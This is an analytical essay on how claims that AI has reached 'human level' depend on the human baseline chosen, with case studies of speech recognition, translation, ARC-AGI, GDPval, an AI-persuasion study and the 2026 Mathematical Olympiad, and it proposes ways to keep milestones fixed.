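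If a forecaster raises the bar and changes nothing else, the date can't get earlier. The dates must therefore differ for other reasons. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development much more than most experts do, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows it down. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates. The Institute's definition also limits the cost and requires the system to be on sale.

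Even the date of 2050 means something different from Legg's. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The Institute's panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected if that happened. The median probability was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. They put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065. A rough interpolation between these figures gives even odds at around 2057. (Combining medians from different questions in this way is only approximate.)

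The comparison class is also in some doubt, because a footnote to the Institute's article describes the AGI question as being about when AI will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, so a reader who took the definition from the footnote would misreport what the median of 2050 refers to.

To find out how much the 90th-percentile cut-off changes the forecast date, the Institute could split its panel at random, giving one half the present definition and the other half the same definition with "90th percentile" changed to "median". Because the occupations, cost limit and rule for deciding when AGI exists would stay the same, any difference between the halves beyond chance would come from the cut-off. The Institute could also ask every panellist about both versions to see how many give the easier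 milestone a later date.

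## When the human benchmark is raised after AI passes it

A forecast can be right or wrong only if its milestone still means the same thing when the date arrives. People often change the human standard after an AI has met it, and critics call this moving the goalposts. They use the phrase for three different things:

- **A correction** replaces a human baseline that somebody measured badly. The task and the comparison class stay the same, and the new figure applies to old AI results as well as new ones.
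- **A new question** replaces a test that turned out to be a poor proxy. Whoever asks it can name something the old test was supposed to predict and that the passing AI can't do, and they accept that the AI passed the old test.
- **A raised bar** keeps a claim such as "AI is below human level" from becoming false. The wording of the claim stays the same while the people behind the word "human" change, and nobody says what result would settle the matter.

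The timing of a change to the human benchmark doesn't show whether it is an honest correction. Few people examine a test closely until a machine passes it, so honest corrections also tend to come just after that.

### Speech recognition

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their speech recognition system had reached human parity. They measured its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, on two standard sets of English telephone calls. These were Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. In 2017, IBM researchers measured human transcribers again and got lower error rates than Microsoft had found for humans.

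| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional transcribers, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system (final version of the 2016 paper) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professional transcribers, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft used its ordinary transcription process, in which a second listener corrects the first one's text. IBM had three people transcribe the calls, had their work checked, and reported the best result of the three. Choosing the best person makes the benchmark a little harder to beat, but IBM's other two transcribers also made far fewer errors on CallHome than Microsoft's had. Microsoft's human baseline was therefore too easy to beat, at least for CallHome. By IBM's figures, neither company's system had reached human level on either set.

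Raising the benchmark was mainly a correction, because the recordings and the kind of worker stayed the same. The milestone was also still achievable. In August 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber.

The Switchboard milestone has therefore counted as met since 2017, even with the corrected baseline, but it covers only one kind of speech. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies on interviews and found average error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Those systems are now old, but showing that AI matches people at speech recognition in general would still require human error rates for a wide range of speakers and recording conditions.

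### Translation

In March 2018, another Microsoft team claimed human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges had scored individual translated sentences for how fully they conveyed the original. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations.

Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same machine translations with human ones. The translators judged some texts one sentence at a time and others as whole articles.

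| What the professionals judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Microsoft's claim to match human translators held up when single sentences were judged for accuracy, where the machine's small lead could be due to chance. It failed for whole articles, which can have faults that don't show in a single sentence, such as translating the same name in several different ways. In 2018, Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test sentences had themselves been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back. The machine did not match people on text first written in Chinese.

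Removing the translated sentences corrected a faulty test. Judging whole articles changed what the test measured, which was reasonable because people read news as articles. The change can't fairly be called a trick to keep machines from passing, since Läubli and colleagues tested the same translations on which Microsoft had based its claim.

Translation has since improved a great deal. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* lists real-time spoken translation among current AI abilities that would have astonished people in the 1990s. But a translation service can be useful without matching a professional translator. The 2024 report from WMT, the main annual comparison of translation systems, is titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* (MT is machine translation). A claim of parity today would need professional judges to evaluate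 translations of whole documents originally written in the source language.

### What "humans solve 100%" means in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a recent case of the same organisation replacing its test twice. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. In versions 1 and 2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Version 3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this was the first major change of format since 2019 and was meant to test exploration, planning and memory as well as reasoning.

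| | Version 1 (2019) | Version 2 (March 2025) | Version 3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Two people for the hidden puzzles | Over 400 untrained people | 486 members of the public |
| Meaning of "humans solve 100%" | The two testers together solved every puzzle | At least two people solved each puzzle | At least two people completed each game |
| Average person's score | 64% (public puzzles, later study) | 60% | 48% (public games, OpenAI's estimate) |

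In all three versions, 100% is a group baseline. The two people who tried the hidden puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. The 64% comes from a much larger study by LeGris and colleagues in 2024. An AI that scored 60% on version 2 would have matched the average tester, but it would appear 40 points behind on a chart that labels 100% as "human".

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that participants in the testing for version 3 attended 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco and were paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. About ten people tried each game once, and games that fewer than two of them completed were returned to the designers or dropped. The human score of 100% therefore results from how the games were chosen and is not a finding about people.

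The rule admits games that most people can't finish. If each person has a chance *p* of completing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten complete it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9.

A game that only one person in five can complete has a 62% chance of qualifying. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games that are consistent with this. All ten people who played one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. Across all 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

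### Scoring efficiency against people

Version 3 also measures how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²,

up to a cap slightly above 100%. When the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes get through the first by luck.

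The score counts only moves in the game, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing marks, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the number of moves as a measure of how much experience a player needs to learn something new, which is a sensible way to compare people and machines. The score leaves out financial cost, which is far lower for people. The cheapest run of the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost about $17,300 for 55 hidden games, or $315 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

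The baseline *h* is the median number of moves among people who completed the level. ARC Prize calls this the median human, but it is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried. If five out of ten testers complete a level, *h* is the third-best result of the ten. METR's task times have the same feature, since they also leave out the people who failed.

At launch, ARC-AGI-3 used the second-best player as its baseline. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026 because one lucky early choice in a game could give a player a move count too low for anyone to beat. Suppose the second-best player took 16 moves on a level and the median player took 20. An AI that took 40 would have scored 16% under the old rule and 25% under the new one. ARC Prize announced the change and explained it months before any AI came near the human level, so this was an open correction that happened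 to lower the bar. But it also changed the cut-off, and ARC Prize kept the name "ARC-AGI-3" for both scales. With a new version number, readers would have known not to compare scores from before and after the change.

### How AI scores rose

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of version 1's hidden puzzles by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. The winning score in 2024 was 53.5%, and that December OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power. On version 2, o3 scored only about 3%. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, well above the average tester's score.

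ARC Prize had a specific reason to distrust these later results. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that while Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving a puzzle, its reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the instructions hadn't mentioned the code or the benchmark. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. This is good evidence that a high score no longer measured what the designers wanted, though it doesn't prove that the model couldn't reason about new puzzles. Version 3 therefore tested something different, and ARC Prize kept the old results on record.

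No leading model scored more than 0.5% on version 3 when it came out in March 2026. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%.

### Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% on the hidden games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long.

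OpenAI had asked for this in July, when two of its staff complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again at every move. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, still below their estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

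ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses because they can add their designers' intelligence to the model's. Its best example is a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The objection applies only weakly to the Provider Adapter, which uses general features that OpenAI sells to every developer and which worked on games the model had never seen.

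Comparisons between models should use the standard harness, because it gives them all the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including the site's own, had mixed harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparisons with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. With it, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

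The argument about harnesses also matters less if the comparison class is the average tester. Even 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score, 48%, which comes from the easier public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but ARC Prize has published the recordings, so anyone can check the estimate.

Astra now stands out less. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia.

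### Did Astra's score show AGI?

OpenAI president Greg Brockman called Astra's release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for doing so was lacking.

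Critics could accuse ARC Prize of raising its standard for AGI. While AI was failing its tests, ARC Prize wrote about the gap between people and machines, saying "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." When it published its human results for version 3, it called them "the receipt" for the statement that AGI did not yet exist. Five months later Astra closed the gap on that test, and ARC Prize said there was still no AGI.

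ARC Prize can fairly answer that a gap between human and AI scores can prove that an AI lacks something, even though closing the gap wouldn't prove that it has everything AGI requires. Similarly, failing an eye test rules out a pilot, but passing one doesn't qualify anybody to fly. ARC Prize also kept the same definition of AGI throughout, which is the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

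The weakness of this arrangement is that AI can never reach the milestone. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", so each pass leads to another test. In December 2024, Chollet suggested an end point, writing that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That rule is usable if someone adds a time limit, such as two years of failed attempts to devise such a task.

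The plans for the next version would break that rule. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Very few of the people who came to the San Francisco centre could design a better AI model. Both abilities are important to measure, but an AI that lacked them would not be below the level of ordinary people. ARC Prize could also no longer describe its series as easy for humans.

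### From ordinary people to geniuses

Many critics argue that "AGI" once meant a machine with the general ability of an ordinary person, and that people now demand original science or great novels while still calling the standard human-level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. He thinks the first large language models were already general, if not very good, and he and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Chen and three colleagues also objected, in their *Nature* commentary, to requirements that no individual meets.

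The list of ten tasks by the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, which Marcus cited in reply to Huang, gives the critics some support. Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the ten call for books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Since the other seven aren't enough, an AI has to reach prize-winning level in at least one of those fields, which almost no human does. But Marcus and Brundage have kept to the list since publishing it in 2024, so they haven't raised the benchmark.

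The opposing view is that each pass showed how narrow the test had been. People treated chess as a measure of thinking until Deep Blue, which could do nothing else, beat Kasparov. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people protect humanity's special status by demoting any ability that machines acquire. That may describe their motives, but they were right to demote chess, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could win without being intelligent in other ways.

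Older definitions help to separate the two complaints. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Ordinary people can do all of that. Breadth was therefore part of the goal from early on, and according to Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American, researchers took up the term AGI around 2000 to return to that goal after projects like Deep Blue. A definition today therefore raises the bar if it requires genius, but not if it only requires breadth.

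Some changes have made the standard easier to meet. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Excluding tasks such as greasing a car helps AI a great deal.

Two AGI pioneers told Musser that current systems fall short, and their objections illustrate the difference between asking a new question and raising the bar. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. He is asking a new question about ordinary people, since an ordinary child learns to talk from far less. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it lacks a creative spark. No result could prove him wrong unless he specifies how creative a system must be and compared with whom.

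### Keeping a milestone fixed

Whoever defines a milestone can prevent most of these arguments by keeping a public record, which takes little work if they start before any AI is close to reaching the milestone.

1. **Fix the comparison and the measurement in advance.** State the reference population, cut-off, tools, tasks and scoring, and the software the AI may use. ARC Prize did part of this in August 2025, when it announced that baselines for version 3 would come from a controlled study and not from people who played online. It didn't settle which harness would count, and that became the main dispute.
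2. **List the faults that would justify a correction.** Examples are errors in the answer key, human testers who rushed, and test questions that leaked into training data. Anyone who corrects the human baseline should recalculate all earlier AI results with it, even if an AI then passes.
3. **Date and number every version.** A corrected baseline could turn version 1.0 into 1.1. Bets and forecasts should name the version they refer to.
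4. **Record a pass as a pass.** The entry should give the date, the AI system, its score and the conditions. Only a correction can withdraw it. A discovery that the test was a poor proxy belongs in a note beside the entry.
5. **Give a harder milestone its own name.** If the new one compares AI with prize-winning scientists, its name should say so, and "human-level" should stay with the old one.

Had someone kept such a record for speech recognition, it would have looked like this by the end of 2017:

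| Milestone and version | Human baseline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard transcription 1.0 | 5.9% errors | Passed October 2016, withdrawn March 2017 after IBM's correction |
| Switchboard transcription 1.1 | 5.1% errors | Matched by Microsoft, August 2017 |
| CallHome transcription 1.0 | 11.3% errors | Passed October 2016, withdrawn March 2017 after IBM's correction |
| CallHome transcription 1.1 | 6.8% errors | Open, with IBM's system at 10.3% |
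| Transcription across accents and noisy recordings 1.0 | Not yet measured | Can't be judged until someone tests people |

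## Checking a claim that AI has reached human level

Whoever keeps a public record of milestones has to decide what counts as a pass. When a company or newspaper announces that AI has matched "humans" or "experts", seven questions help to establish what the test behind the announcement compared:

1. Who were the people, and how did the testers find them?
2. How many were there, and did each result come from one person or several?
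3. Which cut-off did the AI reach: a typical member of the group, a randomly chosen one or the best?
4. What tools, preparation and help did each side have?
5. Did both sides do the same tasks in the same time?
6. Who scored the results, and could they tell the AI's work from a person's?
7. Does the headline name a wider class of people or tasks than the test covered?

A developer that follows a reporting standard such as STREAM will have answered most of the first six questions. The record keeper can answer the seventh just by reading the headline carefully, and can then rewrite it to name only the people and tasks in the test.

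### GDPval and experienced professionals

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of paid computer work named after gross domestic product (GDP). To choose the occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants, software developers, nurses, pharmacists, film editors and private detectives. For nurses, the test covers only desk work, such as writing a care plan.

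The people in OpenAI's comparison group are probably well above the median of their professions, though nobody has measured how far above. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, with a record of promotion and management. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

Each professional wrote tasks based on their own work and produced the document, spreadsheet or design that the AI had to match. The professionals estimated that half of the 220 tasks behind the main results take at least five hours. The paper treats the professionals as working without AI, while OpenAI's models could search the web and run code. The professionals had an advantage too, since they had written the tasks themselves.

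Other members of the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request and the unlabelled submissions, and spent over an hour on each comparison. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Some graders may have guessed which work came from an AI, because submissions from OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's occasionally included the name Grok. If only one of two graders called a tie, that counted as half an agreement. By this measure, graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

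A "win" means that the grader preferred the AI's work, and a "tie" that the two were equally good. Adding wins and ties makes the AI look better than it is, because two equally good workers would each score more than 50%. If *t* is the share of ties, the score for an AI exactly level with the professionals is

win-or-tie rate at parity = (1 + *t*) ÷ 2.

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model reaches parity with the professionals at a win-or-tie rate of 60%, not 50%. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, so it was behind the professionals. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default and offers the combined rate as an option, which avoids this confusion.

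Scores have since risen a lot. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was almost certainly ahead of the professionals on these tasks, because its wins and losses would be equal only if about 70% of its comparisons were ties.

OpenAI's current flagship has no official GDPval score, since the launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own adaptation of the test and rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. This result compares two models, so it can't replace a comparison with people.

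### Why a win isn't a replacement

Suppose an AI's work is exactly as good, and as variable, as that of a randomly chosen professional. It would beat one professional's submission half the time. If ten professionals did the same task, the AI's submission would be the best of the eleven only one time in eleven. GDPval has just one human submission per task, so it compares the AI with a single experienced professional, not the best of several.

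Even a rate of 85% doesn't show how the AI compares with the best professionals. It might beat every professional 85% of the time, which would make it better than all of them, or it might always beat 85% of professionals and always lose to the other 15%. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to give many professionals the same tasks.

Replacing a worker is a different matter again, because somebody has to check the AI's work. In the 2025 paper, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt took 109. If the professional redoes the task whenever the AI's work isn't good enough, the expected time is

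AI's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time,

where *w* is the share of attempts that are good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a *w* of 39%, which gives 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who used it this way was only 1.12 times as fast as one who didn't. If *w* rises to 84.9% and the other times stay the same, the total falls to about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. The employer still needs the professional.

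The calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When a second group of experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its submissions bad or catastrophic (about 3% were catastrophic). They preferred GPT-5's version in another 23%, and most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5's work was therefore often acceptable even when it lost. But an employer would want to know how often professionals make catastrophic mistakes, and the calculation doesn't account for bad human work.

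The main criticism of GDPval is that its tasks are unusually tidy. Graders rated 89% of them well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude work that requires talking to other people, a company's own software or knowledge that nobody has written down. When they shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, and concedes that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down.

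The 220 tasks also cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the paper counts in an American government database of occupations. *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer test of professional work, contrasts GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. The best AI agent it cites on that index had an automation rate of 2.5%. That figure is for older agents and shouldn't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's score, but it suggests how much the choice of work can matter.

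Presentation may also affect the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons when the work was a PDF and 14% when it was plain text. Graders liked the model's layouts, but different occupations produce different kinds of file, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

"Expert territory" fairly describes the people in the test, but the headline's next phrase, "real-world knowledge work", is too broad for a set of self-contained tasks. An accurate record would read, "OpenAI reports that, on well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-5.5's work equalled or beat one experienced professional's submission in about 85% of comparisons."

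### Debate champions and fundraisers

In a June 2026 paper, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute announced that "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". The current version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower title that matches the experiments better.

The researchers ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

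| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

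(The last row uses only the AI results from the coaching experiment. By the same method, the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

These human baselines are unusually strong. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour for the experiment. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

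The debaters also received thorough coaching, in which they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

The table compares averages, so a few exceptional people might still have beaten the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for them by estimating each persuader's effect separately, with the coached debaters counted twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9. The method pulls individual results towards the group's average, which makes sense when each debater had only about 18 conversations but would also hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three persuaders did statistically significantly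 better than the AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been as good as the AI. The experiments therefore found no sign of a person who could beat it, though they can't rule one out.

The human debaters and the AI worked under very different conditions. The humans wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped people from using prepared answers, as they might at work.

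To see how much speed mattered, the researchers made the AI write messages of about the same length as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, whether or not the claims were true.

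Whether this limit makes the comparison fairer depends on what the comparison is for. A campaign choosing between an AI and a team of people to write its text messages should use the unlimited result, because nobody would slow the AI down in practice. Someone who wants to know whether AI argues better per word than a debate champion should use the limited result, which was a draw.

In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with an AI or one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from dividing the first increase by the second. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6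 pence, so the ratio is very uncertain. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

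"Expert humans" is still slightly too broad in the new title. The study included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and everyone was talking to a stranger. Fundraising canvassers usually work face to face, so they couldn't use all their skills in a text chat. The evidence supports this sentence: "In text chats with strangers, AI systems that could write long, instant replies changed opinions more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did on average, and raised more in small donations than the canvassers did."

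### Full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report, adds that seven of the 666 human contestants got the same score.

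The contestants are a clearly defined and very select group, each chosen to represent a country, but they are all under 20 and none are professional mathematicians. An AI that matches the best contestants therefore does not necessarily match the best mathematicians.

The companies and the contestants had the same six problems. Contestants work alone, with no calculator or reference books. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said that its rules prohibited any human intervention. The report doesn't give the length of the limit, the computing power the systems used, or the number of solutions they tried before choosing one to submit.

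The grading is the weakest part of the claim. Xiaohongshu said the solutions went to the Olympiad's organisers, and called its result the first perfect score by a language model under the official judging process. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, also describes both companies' results as officially graded. But neither account quotes or cites a statement from the organisers. Until someone finds a statement that names the systems and their scores, the record should attribute the results to the companies.

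Four other perfect scores have less support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, and AI graders can favour work from their own family of models. Olympiad solutions are proofs, and a small gap in a proof can cost points, so a human expert should check these solutions before anyone treats the six results as equivalent.

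If the grading is right, a system with a perfect score did as well on these problems as anyone in the contest. Because the scale ends at 42, the score can't show that the system is better than the seven contestants who also got everything right. The system, like each of those seven, might be only just good enough to solve the hardest problem, or it might be able to solve far harder ones. Ties also cap the percentile, as they did on GPT-4's biology exam. A system with a perfect score outscores 659 of the 666 contestants, which puts it at the 98.9th percentile.

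A system could also get full marks on six problems partly by luck. If it has a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, it gets all six right 53% of the time. At 80%, it does so 26% of the time, but if ten companies enter systems that good, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets full marks. Companies have little reason to announce a lower score. If Das's results hold up, luck is a less likely explanation, because all four models he tried succeeded.

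Harder problems could distinguish a system from the best contestants, but fewer remain that are hard enough. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so that test also has almost no room to measure further improvement.

The word "humans" in the Straits Times' headline is too vague to be useful. Systems from Google and OpenAI had already reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in 2025, which is well above the typical contestant's score. The new claim compares AI with the top contestants: "Huawei and Xiaohongshu say that their AI systems got full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems, equalling the seven best of 666 contestants under 20."

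### The three verdicts

| | GDPval | Persuasion | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | One professional per task, from a group averaging 14 years' experience | Debaters, canvassers and members of the public | 666 contestants under 20 |
| AI's result | Won or tied 84.9% of comparisons | Beat the average of every group | Equalled the top seven |
| Main weakness | Tidy tasks, with no conversation or missing context | The lead disappears at human writing speed | No published confirmation from the organisers in the press reports |
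| Wording that goes too far | "AI can replace professionals" | "AI is more persuasive than any person" | "AI is better than the best mathematicians" |
| Verdict | Ahead of a single experienced professional on self-contained computer tasks, by OpenAI's figures | Ahead of the tested experts in text chats with strangers | Level with the best contestants, if the grading is confirmed |
| Evidence that would support a stronger claim | Many professionals doing the same tasks, and trials in real jobs | Spoken conversations, with salespeople and negotiators | A statement from the organisers, then harder problems for both sides |
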